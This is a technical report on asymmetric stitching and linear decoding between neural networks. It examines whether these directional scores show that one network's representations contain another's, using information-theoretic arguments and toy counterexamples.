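# Asymmetric stitching and decoding tests of whether one neural network's representations contain another's

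## The question and the basic tests

Asymmetric stitching tests whether one neural network's internal activity can replace another's, and asymmetric decoding tests whether it can predict the other's. Each test can run in two directions, and the two results often differ. For example, a wide image network may replace part of a narrow one with no loss of performance, while the reverse swap works poorly. It is hard to say whether such scores show that the wide network contains all of the narrow one's concepts and others too.

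A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer turns a list of numbers into another list, with one number, called an activation, per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, define the representation at a layer as a matrix of activations with one row per input and one column per neuron, so a thousand images and 512 neurons give a 1,000 × 512 matrix. Each row is the network's representation of one image. The order of the columns is arbitrary, so neuron 12 of one network need not correspond to neuron 12 of another. Anyone comparing two networks must therefore first decide which transformations to treat as unimportant. Klabunde and colleagues list options ranging from reordering the neurons, through rotations, to affine maps (multiplication by any invertible matrix plus a constant shift).

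Suppose a small image classifier has a layer with two neurons, which track the height and width of the object in the picture on a logarithmic scale. If a large classifier has the same two neurons and a third for colour, the small network's concepts are nested in the large one's. If the large one tracks height and colour but not width, the two sets of concepts overlap. If it tracks area, aspect ratio and colour, the two networks have rival sets of concepts for the same information. On a log scale, area is height plus width and aspect ratio is height minus width, so one can calculate the object's height and width exactly from the large network's neurons, even though neither is among its concepts.

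### Stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the first of the two tests, and published it at a computer vision conference the following year. It goes like this:

1. Train two networks separately and freeze their weights.
2. Keep the bottom layers of one network, the source (the bottom is the end nearest the image), and the top layers of the other, the receiver.
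3. Put a small trainable map, the stitcher, between them.
4. Train the stitcher, and nothing else, on the receiver's task.
5. Measure the error of the combined network on fresh images and subtract the error of the intact receiver.

The result of step 5 is the stitching penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \mathcal{L}(\text{receiver top} \circ \text{stitcher} \circ \text{source bottom}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{receiver})$$

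Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, gave the penalty its formal definition, with the first term being the lowest loss that any stitcher in an allowed family can reach. In practice they approximate that minimum by gradient descent. A penalty of zero or below means that the source's layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own did. (Their text has "non-negative" at this point, which must be a slip, since a positive penalty means that the stitched network does worse.)

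Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, as the receiver. On its own, it got 43% of ImageNet validation images wrong on its first guess. They joined AlexNet's top layers to the bottom layers of three other networks, one trained on ImageNet, one on photographs of places, and one on a mixture of the two. Without a stitcher, the hybrids failed on more than 99% of images. With a stitcher after the first convolutional layer, all three matched AlexNet's 43%. At the fifth convolutional layer, the error was 50% for the ImageNet source (a penalty of 7 points), 65% for the places source (22 points) and 52% for the mixed source (9 points). Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic image codes and that late ones are more specific to the task. But they reported stitches into AlexNet only, so their results don't show how well AlexNet's bottom layers would work under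 the top of the places network, where the task would be to recognise scenes.

The stitcher's capacity has to be limited, because a powerful stitcher could learn the task by itself and make any source look good. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept it close to linear. In convolutional networks they used a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position of the image but cannot move information between positions. As a control, they ran the same test with a randomly initialised network as the source. The penalty was high, especially when the cut was deep, which is some evidence that the stitcher was not learning the task itself. When they fine-tuned the receiver's whole top half instead of using a stitcher, the test could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

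### Linear decoding

The second test drops the receiver's task altogether. An experimenter records both networks' activations on the same images, fits each of the receiver's neurons as a weighted sum of the source's neurons, and asks how much of the receiver's variance the fit predicts:

$$R^2(\text{source} \to \text{receiver}) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the receiver}}$$

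Both quantities are sums over all of the receiver's neurons. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than guessing each neuron's average. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) presented this statistic as a possible similarity index in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, and said they knew of nobody who had used it for that purpose on neural networks. They also noted that it treats the source and the receiver differently. An invertible linear transformation of the source does not change the score, because the regression can undo it, but transforming the receiver can, because stretching one of its directions gives that direction a larger share of the variance.

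The toy classifiers show that the score detects missing information but does not distinguish the nested case from the rival one. If height, width and colour vary independently and every neuron is scaled to the same variance, large → small scores 1 in the nested case, because the large network has copies of both of the small one's neurons. Small → large scores 2/3, because nothing in the small network predicts colour. The scores are the same in the rival case, where area and aspect ratio replace height and width, because the regression can convert between the two pairs by adding and subtracting. An affine stitcher would make the same conversion, so the large → small stitching penalty would not distinguish the two cases either.

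The size of the asymmetry also doesn't reliably show how much information is missing. If the colour neuron had a hundredth of the variance of each of the other neurons, small → large would score 0.995, even though the small network would encode no more about colour than before.

Regression can also mislead when there are too few images. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity index unaffected by invertible linear transformations of a representation cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many independent neurons as there are examples. A source with that many independent neurons fits any receiver perfectly on the images used for the regression. Some convolutional layers have more neurons than their training set has images, so a high R² is weak evidence unless it is measured on images not used for the fit.

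Stitching and decoding can give different results for the same pair of networks. Decoding tests whether a map can reproduce all of the receiver's activity, including whatever its upper layers ignore, while stitching tests only whether the map provides what those layers need for the task. Lenc and Vedaldi found this difference when they trained maps to undo the effect of a vertical flip inside AlexNet. From the third convolutional layer on, maps trained to reconstruct the activations did so more closely than maps trained on the classification task, but they led to worse classification.

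### Why a symmetric score cannot express containment

Most comparisons of networks use neither test. They use a single score for the pair, and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is among the most widely used according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). CKA first builds a table for each network of how similar its representations of every two images are, and then measures how well the two tables agree. In the linear version, with $X$ and $Y$ the two centred representation matrices,

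$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and exchanging $X$ and $Y$ changes nothing. Containment is a claim that can hold one way and fail the other, and a score that is the same both ways has no room for it. The nested toy classifiers get a CKA of 0.82. So do two networks with eleven independent neurons each, nine of them shared, where neither contains the other.

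*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends symmetric scores when the aim is only to measure how well two systems align, rather than to map one into the other's space or train one to resemble the other. The reasons given are that a description of a relationship should not depend on which system comes first, and that directional measures from information theory, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are hard to interpret. That seems right for measuring how alike two systems are. But Muttenthaler and colleagues also acknowledge that symmetric measures can hide which system contains more information, or which is noisier, and containment is a question about which system contains more information.

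Regression alone can mislead. Suppose one system devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another does the reverse. Regression predicts each system perfectly from the other, so it scores them as identical, although most of their activity serves different purposes. Linear CKA would be about 0.02 if the signals are independent. Both results are correct, because regression is sensitive to whether a signal is present at all, while CKA is sensitive to how much of the activity it takes up. Muttenthaler and colleagues, who give this example, therefore recommend using several measures.

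### Which way the arrow points

The literature has no standard names for the two roles. Lenc and Vedaldi wrote an arrow from the bottom network to the top one. *Model Stitching* (2023) uses the terms "sender" and "receiver". Bansal and colleagues have network A supply the bottom layers in their abstract but the top layers in their definitions, which is easy to misread. This report always writes source → receiver, where the source is the network whose activity is the input and the receiver is the network that takes in that activity or whose own activity the regression predicts.

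Without a convention for direction, a phrase like "large networks absorb small ones' layers" could describe two opposite experiments. The first, small → large, puts the small network's bottom layers under the large network's top layers. If performance doesn't drop, the small network's representation has everything the large network's top layers need, which suggests that the large network's task-relevant information lies within the small network's. The second, large → small, puts the large network's bottom layers under the small network's top layers, and success suggests that the small network's information lies within the large network's. The phrase is confusing because it describes the first experiment but sounds like the conclusion drawn from the second.

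In both tests, successfully mapping from a source network to a receiver is evidence that the source's representations contain the receiver's. If large networks contain small ones, mapping from large to small should give a low stitching penalty or a high decoding R², and mapping from small to large should give a worse result. Bansal and colleagues saw this pattern when they stitched wide and narrow versions of one architecture. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that the allowed maps were too simple to find what was there.

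### Where the question came from

Networks trained separately on the same data end up with different weights, and Lenc and Vedaldi asked whether these differences were genuine or only apparent. This is a question about equivalence rather than containment. Bansal and colleagues widened it by describing two deliberately extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" picture, every change of starting weights, data or architecture produces a network whose representations are incompatible with the others'. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them.

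The second picture predicts one-way results because one network represents the same concepts more accurately than the other. Bansal and colleagues give the example of curve detectors, which all vision networks would have but which would be more accurate in a network with more data or more neurons. Large → small stitching would then succeed and small → large would fall short, even though both networks had the same concepts. They also describe an alternative that could have occurred, in which a network trained on few images might learn only simple features, such as sky or horizontal lines, while one trained on many learned only complex ones, such as a blue eye or a furry ear. The weaker network's upper layers would be unable to use those complex features, and more training would have replaced the old concepts instead of adding to them.

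A separate line of thought comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), by John Wentworth, sets out a hypothesis with three parts. The first is that for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far from the system. For balls bouncing in a box, the summary consists of the total energy, the number of balls and the volume, and chaos wipes out all other information. The second part is that these summaries are everyday human concepts, and the third is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same ones. If all this is true, a person's concept of a tree should have a close counterpart inside a capable AI system, and Wentworth argues that alignment would become dramatically simpler. He says the hypothesis needs testing, and one of the open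 problems he lists is how to check efficiently whether a system has learned a given abstraction.

The third part is that different systems converge, but it doesn't cover what happens when one is much bigger than the other. A later forum project, *Contrapositive Natural Abstraction*, asks whether sufficiently larger models contain the abstractions of smaller ones. The author describes this question as the project's ultimate aim but offers no theorem or experiment that settles it, and notes at the top of the post that their focus has since shifted substantially. The post models what a system knows as a causal graph, a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and doesn't specify whether the "abstractions" are the whole graph, its nodes or its edges. In a reply to a comment, the author adds that this graph is very distinct from the neural network that runs it, which may spread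 one abstraction over many neurons. Stitching and decoding work on the neurons, so drawing a conclusion about the graph from their scores requires a further assumption about how the neurons encode it.

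## Theory: what a one-way map between representations proves

If a wide network's layers can be stitched into a narrow network without loss of performance, a natural conclusion is that the wide network's representation contains the narrow one's. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) state this conclusion precisely and set out to prove it in their ICML paper, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Their results concern information about a stated target, and extending them to concepts requires several more premises.

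### Containment as conditional information

Write $X$ for the input that both networks receive, $Y$ for the target (for example, the label of a photograph), $Z_1$ for the source's representation and $Z_2$ for the receiver's. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If cats and dogs are equally common, the uncertainty $H(Y)$ about which of them a photograph shows is 1 bit. $H(Y \mid Z_1)$ is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the source's activations and can make perfect use of them. Containment depends on the conditional mutual information:

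$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = H(Y \mid Z_1) - H(Y \mid Z_1, Z_2)$$

This is how much the receiver's representation adds to what the source's representation already reveals about the label $Y$. If it is zero, the source has all the information that the receiver has about $Y$, and Almudévar and Ortega call the source a "Markov blanket" between the receiver and $Y$. If it is zero in both directions, they call the two representations functionally similar.

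Their main proposition is that a perfect stitcher from the source to the receiver, one that leaves the loss unchanged, exists if and only if $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = 0$. It assumes that the receiver's top layers, or head, are Bayes-optimal, which means that for each receiver activation they output the true probability of every label given that activation. The loss is cross-entropy, and the lowest cross-entropy achievable from a representation $Z$ is $H(Y \mid Z)$.

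If the source contains the receiver's information about the label, the receiver's activation adds nothing about the label once the source's activation is known. For each source activation, a stitcher could then randomly draw one of the receiver activations that tend to occur with it. The drawn activations have the same statistical relation to the labels as the real ones, so the head's loss stays the same. A deterministic stitcher can do at least as well by choosing, for each source activation, the receiver activation that gives the lowest loss. This holds only if the stitcher can be any function, and Almudévar and Ortega likewise assume enough capacity.

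The other half of the proof starts from a perfect stitcher and uses the data processing inequality, which holds for any fixed function $s$:

$$I(s(Z_1); Y) \le I(Z_1; Y)$$

Processing a representation can lose information about the label but can't add any. Although the stitcher is fitted to labels, it is a fixed function after training, so it can't add information about the labels of new images either. If a stitched network reaches a certain loss on new images, the source's representation must therefore contain enough information to reach that loss. The Bayes-optimal head's loss on the receiver's representation is $H(Y \mid Z_2)$. A perfect stitch therefore implies that $H(Y \mid Z_1) \le H(Y \mid Z_2)$, meaning the source leaves no more uncertainty about the label than the receiver does.

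### Equal loss without containment

Almudévar and Ortega conclude from this that the source contains all the information the receiver has about the label. This doesn't follow in general, because two representations can leave the same amount of uncertainty about the label while containing different information about it.

Suppose that two networks classify photographs of cats and dogs, and each represents a photograph with a single neuron that encodes its prediction. The source misclassifies every dark photograph, and the receiver misclassifies every blurred one. Each problem affects 10% of photographs, independently of the other and of the animal. Either prediction alone leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the animal, so a stitcher that copies the prediction has zero penalty in either direction. But both predictions together leave only about 0.26 bits. So $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$ is about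 0.21 bits, and each network has information about the animal that the other lacks, even though stitching works perfectly both ways.

A stitcher trained on the task is not trained on paired activations from the two networks, so the experiment compares only how well each representation predicts the label. Containment also depends on whether the two networks make their mistakes on the same images. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of the weaker comparison. David Blackwell's comparison of experiments, as *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) summarises it, ranks sources of information by the quality of the decisions they permit across decision problems. *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck* (2018) gives a version that closely resembles stitching, in which a decoder is sufficient for a channel if some randomised map at the decoder's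 input makes the two equal. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) points out that Blackwell's condition uses only each source's own relation to the target. The condition establishes that *some* joint distribution of the two sources would have the required independence, but not that the actual one does. The cat and dog networks tie in Blackwell's ranking. Two networks that both failed on the same dark photographs would also tie, but each of them would contain the other's information.

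The step is valid if the receiver predicts the label without error, because a zero penalty then means that the source also leaves no uncertainty about the label, and the receiver has nothing to add. It is also valid if the source's representation is a function of the receiver's, as when the source is a later layer of the same network. Most stitching experiments between separate networks meet neither condition. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined other networks to AlexNet after the first convolutional layer and found no penalty, AlexNet was misclassifying 43% of the images. Such a result shows only that the source is as useful as the receiver's own layers for this task, through this head.

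The assumption of a Bayes-optimal head also matters. A bird classifier could have a neuron for wing shape that its top layers ignore, even though wing shape would help them classify birds. A source with no information about wing shape could then replace the layer containing that neuron. The stitching penalty would be zero, even though $I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1)$ would be positive.

### Usable information

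The proposition also allows stitchers of unlimited complexity, whereas experimenters keep theirs close to linear. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply the theory for limited decoders. They first fix a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that an observer may use to make predictions, which they call a predictive family (here, the decoder family). They then replace the uncertainty of an ideal observer with the best loss that a member of the family can reach:

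$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[z](y)\right]$$

Usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y)$, is how far this loss falls below the lowest loss the family can reach without input.

If the family contains every function, this measure is ordinary mutual information. If the family contains only linear maps with Gaussian errors of fixed size, the measure equals $R^2$ multiplied by the total variance of $Y$. The linear decoding score therefore measures the information available to an observer who can only compute weighted sums of activations. It is also easier to estimate than ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for a linear family with bounded inputs and weights, the estimation error with $n$ examples shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

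Usable information doesn't obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. But the encrypted version would be nearly useless to a language model. Decrypting it adds usable information without adding any mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features in machine learning, which only make existing information more usable.

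In stitching and decoding, a success is therefore more conclusive than a failure. A low loss on fresh data shows that the source has the information, whatever the decoder family, because no decoder can achieve a loss below $H(Y \mid Z)$. A high loss shows only that no decoder in the family could extract the information.

It also means that a directional result can have two causes. One representation may hold information that the other lacks, or the two may hold the same information but be easier to map in one direction. Ordinary mutual information is symmetric, so a difference appears only when it is compared with the total information in each representation. Usable information can differ between directions even when each representation completely determines the other. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cryptographic one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. The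 relation between two networks' representations can be much simpler than that and still let an affine map work in only one direction.

### The penalty as usable information, and its zero floor

Almudévar and Ortega use this theory to reinterpret the stitching penalty. Their derivation goes like this:

1. Take the receiver's head $h_2$ as fixed, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of allowed stitchers.
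2. Define a decoder family with two kinds of member: the head applied to the receiver's own representation, and the head applied to a stitched version of the source's.
3. An observer who has only the source can use only the stitched kind. The best available loss is that of the best stitched network, $\ell_{\text{stitched}}$.
4. An observer who has both representations can use either kind, so the best available loss is the smaller of $\ell_{\text{stitched}}$ and the intact receiver's loss, $\ell_{\text{intact}}$.
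5. Subtract the second observer's loss from the first's.

The result is the usable information that the receiver adds to the source:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z_2 \to Y \mid Z_1) = \max\left(0,\ \ell_{\text{stitched}} - \ell_{\text{intact}}\right)$$

As long as stitching does some harm, the receiver's usable advantage over the source equals the stitching penalty, so training a stitcher to minimise cross-entropy also minimises that advantage.

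This identity follows almost directly from the choice of family, which lets an observer with access to both representations use either one but not combine them. For the cat and dog networks, the ordinary conditional information is 0.21 bits, all of which comes from comparing the two verdicts. No member of the family can make that comparison, so the formula gives zero. A more permissive family would give a positive value, but it would no longer correspond to a stitching experiment.

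Flooring the penalty at zero discards some of the result. Suppose the receiver misclassifies 10% of photographs, its head has learned to assign 90% probability to the answer it chooses, and a new source never errs. If the stitcher always passes on the correct animal, the head assigns 90% to the right answer on every photograph, for a loss of 0.15 bits compared with 0.47 for the intact receiver. The penalty is −0.32 bits, but the formula turns it into 0, the same value as for a source that only matches the receiver. Almudévar and Ortega either assume that the stitched network never beats the intact one or write the floor explicitly. Neither approach is suitable for testing whether better networks learn more accurate versions of the same features, as in the "Anna Karenina" picture, because that picture predicts negative penalties when the source is the better network.

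In their experiments, Almudévar and Ortega divide the stitched network's accuracy by the intact receiver's. They intend this score to lie between 0 and 1, but in this example it would be 100/90, or about 1.11, because the stitched network is more accurate than the receiver. They score a pair of networks by the lower of its two directional scores, so a pair cannot score highly if only one direction works. Determining which representation contains the other requires keeping the two scores separate.

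### Decoding the whole representation

The same framework covers linear decoding if the target is the receiver's own activity instead of a label. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations representationally similar if each has all the information about the input $X$ that the other has. They measure this by the uncertainty about $Z_2$ that remains for an observer who knows $Z_1$ and can use only the decoder family. The input to an ordinary network fully determines its activations, so one term of the conditional information drops out. With Gaussian errors of fixed variance, the remaining term is proportional to mean squared error. Dividing that error by the receiver's variance and subtracting the result from 1 gives the directional $R^2$.

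Enlarging the decoder family can never lower this score, because the larger family includes every map in the smaller one. Almudévar and Ortega fitted three nested families to their layer pairs: rotations, rotations with one overall scaling factor, and affine maps. For every pair, affine maps gave the highest score and pure rotations the lowest. Two layers can therefore look quite different under rotations and nearly identical under affine maps. Containment claims also depend on the decoder family, so they need to name it.

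Symmetric scores such as CKA fit the same scheme. Across fully connected networks, CKA closely tracked the score for rotations with scaling ($R^2$ = 0.94). So did representational similarity analysis, which compares how dissimilar every pair of inputs is in each network (0.91). The match was looser for SVCCA, which keeps only the strongest directions in each representation (0.65). *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* also connects CKA and related measures to linear decoders. Someone who reports a CKA value has therefore implicitly chosen a decoder family, although a symmetric score still doesn't show which representation can be mapped onto the other.

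If two representations can each reproduce the other exactly, both can be used for the same tasks. Almudévar and Ortega found that as $R^2$ approached 1, so did the chance that the stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. They also found that high functional similarity often occurred with low representational similarity, since two networks can encode the same task-relevant information and differ in what else they encode. But the guarantee applies only when $R^2$ is exactly 1. The small toy classifier in the previous section predicted the large one with an $R^2$ of 0.995 but had no information about colour, so it would be useless for naming colours.

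Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, analyse deep linear networks and find that two networks can be similar in function without being similar in representation, and vice versa. This is compatible with the guarantee, which concerns what an ideal head could do with a representation. Two networks with identical hidden layers can behave differently if their top layers differ.

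### Fine tasks and coarse tasks

If two representations have the same information about a dog's breed, they must also have the same information about anything one can calculate from the breed, such as whether the dog is a terrier. Almudévar and Ortega state the general result that if two representations are functionally similar for a target $Y$, they are also functionally similar for any coarser target $g(Y)$. The finest possible target is the input itself, so they treat representational similarity as the limiting case of functional similarity.

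They checked this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that also form 20 broader groups. They froze networks trained on the 100 classes, fitted a new linear head for the 20 groups, and stitched every pair of networks on both tasks. The similarity score for the 20 groups was at least as high as the score for the 100 classes, apart from rare exceptions among very similar pairs, which they attribute to noise in training.

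The general result is sound when "functionally similar" means that the conditional information is zero. The version for limited stitchers is less secure because it relies on the stitching loss, which raises the same problem as before. Suppose the fine task has four classes (kitten, adult cat, puppy and adult dog) and the coarse task is to tell cats from dogs. One network recognises only the species on 90% of photographs and only the age on the rest. For the other, these proportions are reversed. Each network always resolves one of the two bits, so they have the same loss on the fine task and stitch into each other perfectly. On the coarse task, the first leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty on average and the second leaves 0.9.

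So the CIFAR-100 result shows that cases like this are rare among the networks tested, which the proof doesn't guarantee. But part of the pattern would appear with any networks, because a stitched network that guessed at random would get 5% of the coarse labels right and only 1% of the fine ones.

This matters for stitching experiments that use a single task. Networks that stitch well on 1,000 object classes should usually stitch well on broader categories too, but they may not on finer distinctions, or on properties such as lighting and position that can't be worked out from the class.

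### How often the two directions differ

Almudévar and Ortega also tested how common asymmetry is. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, which covered 14 architectures and six datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. For each pair they trained one stitcher in each direction and subtracted one accuracy ratio from the other. The distribution of differences peaked at zero and had heavy tails, so many pairs worked about equally well both ways, but a substantial number worked much better one way than the other. Almudévar and Ortega suggest the peak comes from neighbouring layers whose representations are nearly the same.

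The layer counts in the paper's appendix imply that the 12,459 pairs include both orders of every pair and each layer paired with itself, which leaves 6,053 two-way comparisons between different layers. About a quarter of the 12,459 pairs match two layers of the same network, where one would expect depth alone to cause differences.

They attribute the tails to loss of information. A layer's input contains everything in its output, since the layer computes one from the other, but the output can lack some of what was in the input if the layer discards information. This reasoning holds for stitchers that can compute any function, but these stitchers were linear layers and 1 × 1 convolutions, which often can't reproduce the nonlinear computation between an early layer and a late one. Stitching from the early layer to the late one can then fail even though the early layer contains the late one's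 information, and the measured asymmetry could even be the reverse of the true one.

The test paired fully connected networks only with each other and convolutional networks only with each other, and it included no transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Almudévar and Ortega also pooled all the differences without sorting them by network size. Their result is good evidence that one direction isn't enough, but it leaves open whether larger networks tend to contain smaller ones.

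### Different concepts, same scores

Even a perfect measurement in both directions can fail to identify how two sets of concepts are related, as the toy classifiers in the previous section showed for nested and rival concepts. A larger example adds two more cases. Let $a$, $b$, $c$, $d$ and $e$ be independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1. A small network $S$ has two neurons, which encode $a$ and $b$. The table gives the linear $R^2$ between $S$ and four possible large networks, each with four neurons.

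| Neurons of $L$ | $R^2$, $L \to S$ | $R^2$, $S \to L$ | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a,\ b,\ c,\ d$ | 1 | 0.5 | nested: $L$ has both of $S$'s neurons |
| $a,\ c,\ d,\ e$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | overlapping: they share only $a$ |
| $\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\ \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2},\ c,\ d$ | 1 | 0.5 | rotated: same information, different axes |
| $a,\ b$, rescaled $a^2$ and $b^2$ | 1 | 0.5 | recoded: $S$ determines all of $L$ |

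In the nested case, $L$ predicts both of $S$'s neurons exactly, and $S$ predicts two of $L$'s four.

In the overlapping case, $L$ predicts one of $S$'s two neurons and $S$ predicts one of $L$'s four. The score is still higher for $L \to S$, although $L$ has no information about $b$ and neither network contains the other. The asymmetry comes only from $L$ having twice as many neurons. The large network predicts the small one better than the reverse in both this case and the nested one, so reporting only that result doesn't distinguish them. The $L \to S$ score reaches 1 only in the nested case.

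The rotated case does reach 1, for the same reason as the classifier that tracked area and aspect ratio. The best single neuron of $L$ for matching $a$ or $b$ explains only half the variance of that feature, so no neuron is a copy of either.

The recoded case needs factors with a symmetric, continuous distribution, such as the bell curve. The squares are then uncorrelated with the factors they come from, so a linear map from $S$ can't predict them. The scores exactly match those of the nested case, even though $L$ has no information that $S$ lacks. The asymmetry comes from dimensions that $L$ computes from the shared information. An observer who could square numbers would score 1 in both directions.

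A linear score can also miss containment. Let the factors be coin flips with values of +1 and −1, let $S$ have a single neuron for the product $ab$, and let $L$ have neurons for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. $L$ determines $S$ completely, because multiplying its neurons for $a$ and $b$ gives $ab$. But $ab$ is uncorrelated with every neuron in $L$. For example, $ab \times a$ equals $b$, because $a^2$ is always 1, and $b$ averages zero. The linear $R^2$ for $L \to S$ is therefore 0, but it rises to 1 if the decoder can also use products of pairs of neurons. The $R^2$ for $S \to L$ stays at 0 for any decoder, because knowing the product doesn't help predict whether $a$ or $b$ is positive.

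With stitching, the task can also reverse the favoured direction. In the earlier example of overlapping networks, $S = (a, b)$ and $L = (a, c, d, e)$, where each variable is a coin flip. If the task is to name both $a$ and $b$, $S$ is always right, while $L$ has to guess $b$ and is right half of the time. Putting $S$'s layers under $L$'s head ($S \to L$) does not lower $L$'s accuracy, because that head uses only $a$. Putting $L$'s layers under $S$'s head ($L \to S$) halves $S$'s accuracy. Stitching correctly shows that $S$ has all of $L$'s information about this task, whereas linear decoding of the same pair favours $L \to S$.

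### From contained information to concept inclusion

Concept inclusion means that each concept the smaller network uses is also a concept the larger network uses. To infer it from a successful large → small map, one needs all of the following premises:

1. The success shows that the large network's representation contains the information in the small network's.
2. The large network represents that information itself, and the decoder did not have to compute it.
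3. The large network represents it along the same axes as the small one.
4. Those axes are concepts that both networks use.

**Inferring containment from a successful map** is problematic partly because success is a matter of degree. An $R^2$ of 0.9 in one direction and 0.6 in the other is an asymmetry, but the unexplained tenth of the variance could be an entire low-variance concept. For stitching, equal loss is also compatible with different knowledge, and a stitcher trained on the task may not reproduce the receiver's activity at all. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites earlier work in which such stitchers improved accuracy by producing activations outside the receiver's normal range.

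Even when one representation contains all the information in another, a successful map between them may reflect the decoder's computation rather than concepts already present in the source. The raw input is an example. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the input itself trivially satisfies the definition of a sufficient representation, one that keeps all the information about a target. A photograph's pixels determine every activation of every deterministic network that processes it, so a powerful enough decoder can map pixels perfectly to the activations of any such network, while the reverse map usually fails. A large network that contained a small one would be expected to show the same asymmetry. The asymmetry therefore can't prove that one network contains another's concepts, because by that standard an image file would contain the concepts of every vision network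 trained on such images.

A good reply is to limit the decoder. An affine map from pixels can't recognise a dog, so if an affine map from a network's late layers can, the network must have done most of the computation needed to recognise it. But when a limited decoder fails, the information may still be present, as the product example shows. Affine maps can also do some computation themselves, such as adding log height and log width to get log area. Whether a network that tracks height and width thereby "represents" area is partly a matter of definition. In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) use the retina to show how much depends on the definition. The retina's output contains information about which object someone is looking at, but making it explicit takes a lot of further processing. One could say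 that the retina represents the object for its own brain, which has the right decoder, just as an encrypted file represents its contents for whoever has the key.

A linear test is least informative about **the choice of axes**, because an affine map can undo any rotation of the source. The rotation between two networks' axes has one free angle if they share a two-dimensional subspace, and 130,816 if they share 512 dimensions. Removing irrelevant information from both networks would not determine the axes. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) shows that representations which keep only the information needed for the best prediction all contain the same information, but may use different coordinates for it.

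I think there is a good case that the axes don't matter for some layers, because a layer that reads a representation through a full weight matrix can absorb any rotation. If so, it would be a mistake to treat individual neurons as concepts, and the shared subspace would be the right unit of comparison. The conclusion would then change from "the same concepts" to "the same subspace". But many networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and such a function treats a rotated code differently. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about brains, where connections are sparse, so a rotated code may not be equivalent for the neurons that have to read it. Evidence about axes has to come from comparing single features across networks.

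The remaining question is **whether the networks use what the map finds**. A network can carry information that has no effect on its output. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations* shows formally that adding an unused variable to a sufficient representation leaves the best possible prediction unchanged. Baker and colleagues state that linear decoding can't establish use, since it only measures whether information is available in a particular format. Stitching does show that the receiver's head can use what the stitcher gives it. But the experimenter discards the source's own top layers, so a good stitch is no evidence that the source network used the information in the same way, or at all.

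Finding out whether a network uses the information in its representations requires intervening on them. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* describes ablation, in which researchers disable groups of units thought to carry some information and measure the effect on performance. The paper uses the results to test whether similarity measures are sensitive to functional changes.

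A one-way success is still some evidence for concept inclusion. If the large network had the small one's concepts as separate neurons, $L \to S$ would reach 1, so a well-measured score far below 1 is strong evidence against that simple form of inclusion. A score of 1 rules out the overlapping case in the table, but it doesn't distinguish between the nested, rotated and recoded cases, because all three predict the same $L \to S$ score and the same $S \to L$ score.

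### Four claims of increasing strength

It helps to state exactly which claim a given experiment supports. For a concept that the small network uses, such as the height of an object, one could claim any of these about the large network:

- **The information is present.** Some function recovers the object's height from the large network's representation. Any decoder that works on fresh data is enough to show this, however complicated it is. Raw pixels usually meet this standard too.
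- **It is simply decodable.** A function from a stated, limited family recovers it. Linear decoding with an $R^2$ near 1 supports this claim for linear maps, and says nothing about what a different reader of the representation would find easy.
- **It is present as a separate feature.** The large network has a particular neuron or direction that tracks height and stays the same when only other properties change. The rotated network in the table has no neuron like this for $a$ or $b$, although both are perfectly decodable.
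- **The network uses that feature.** Changing the feature changes the network's later activity or output in the way one would expect if the object's height had changed.

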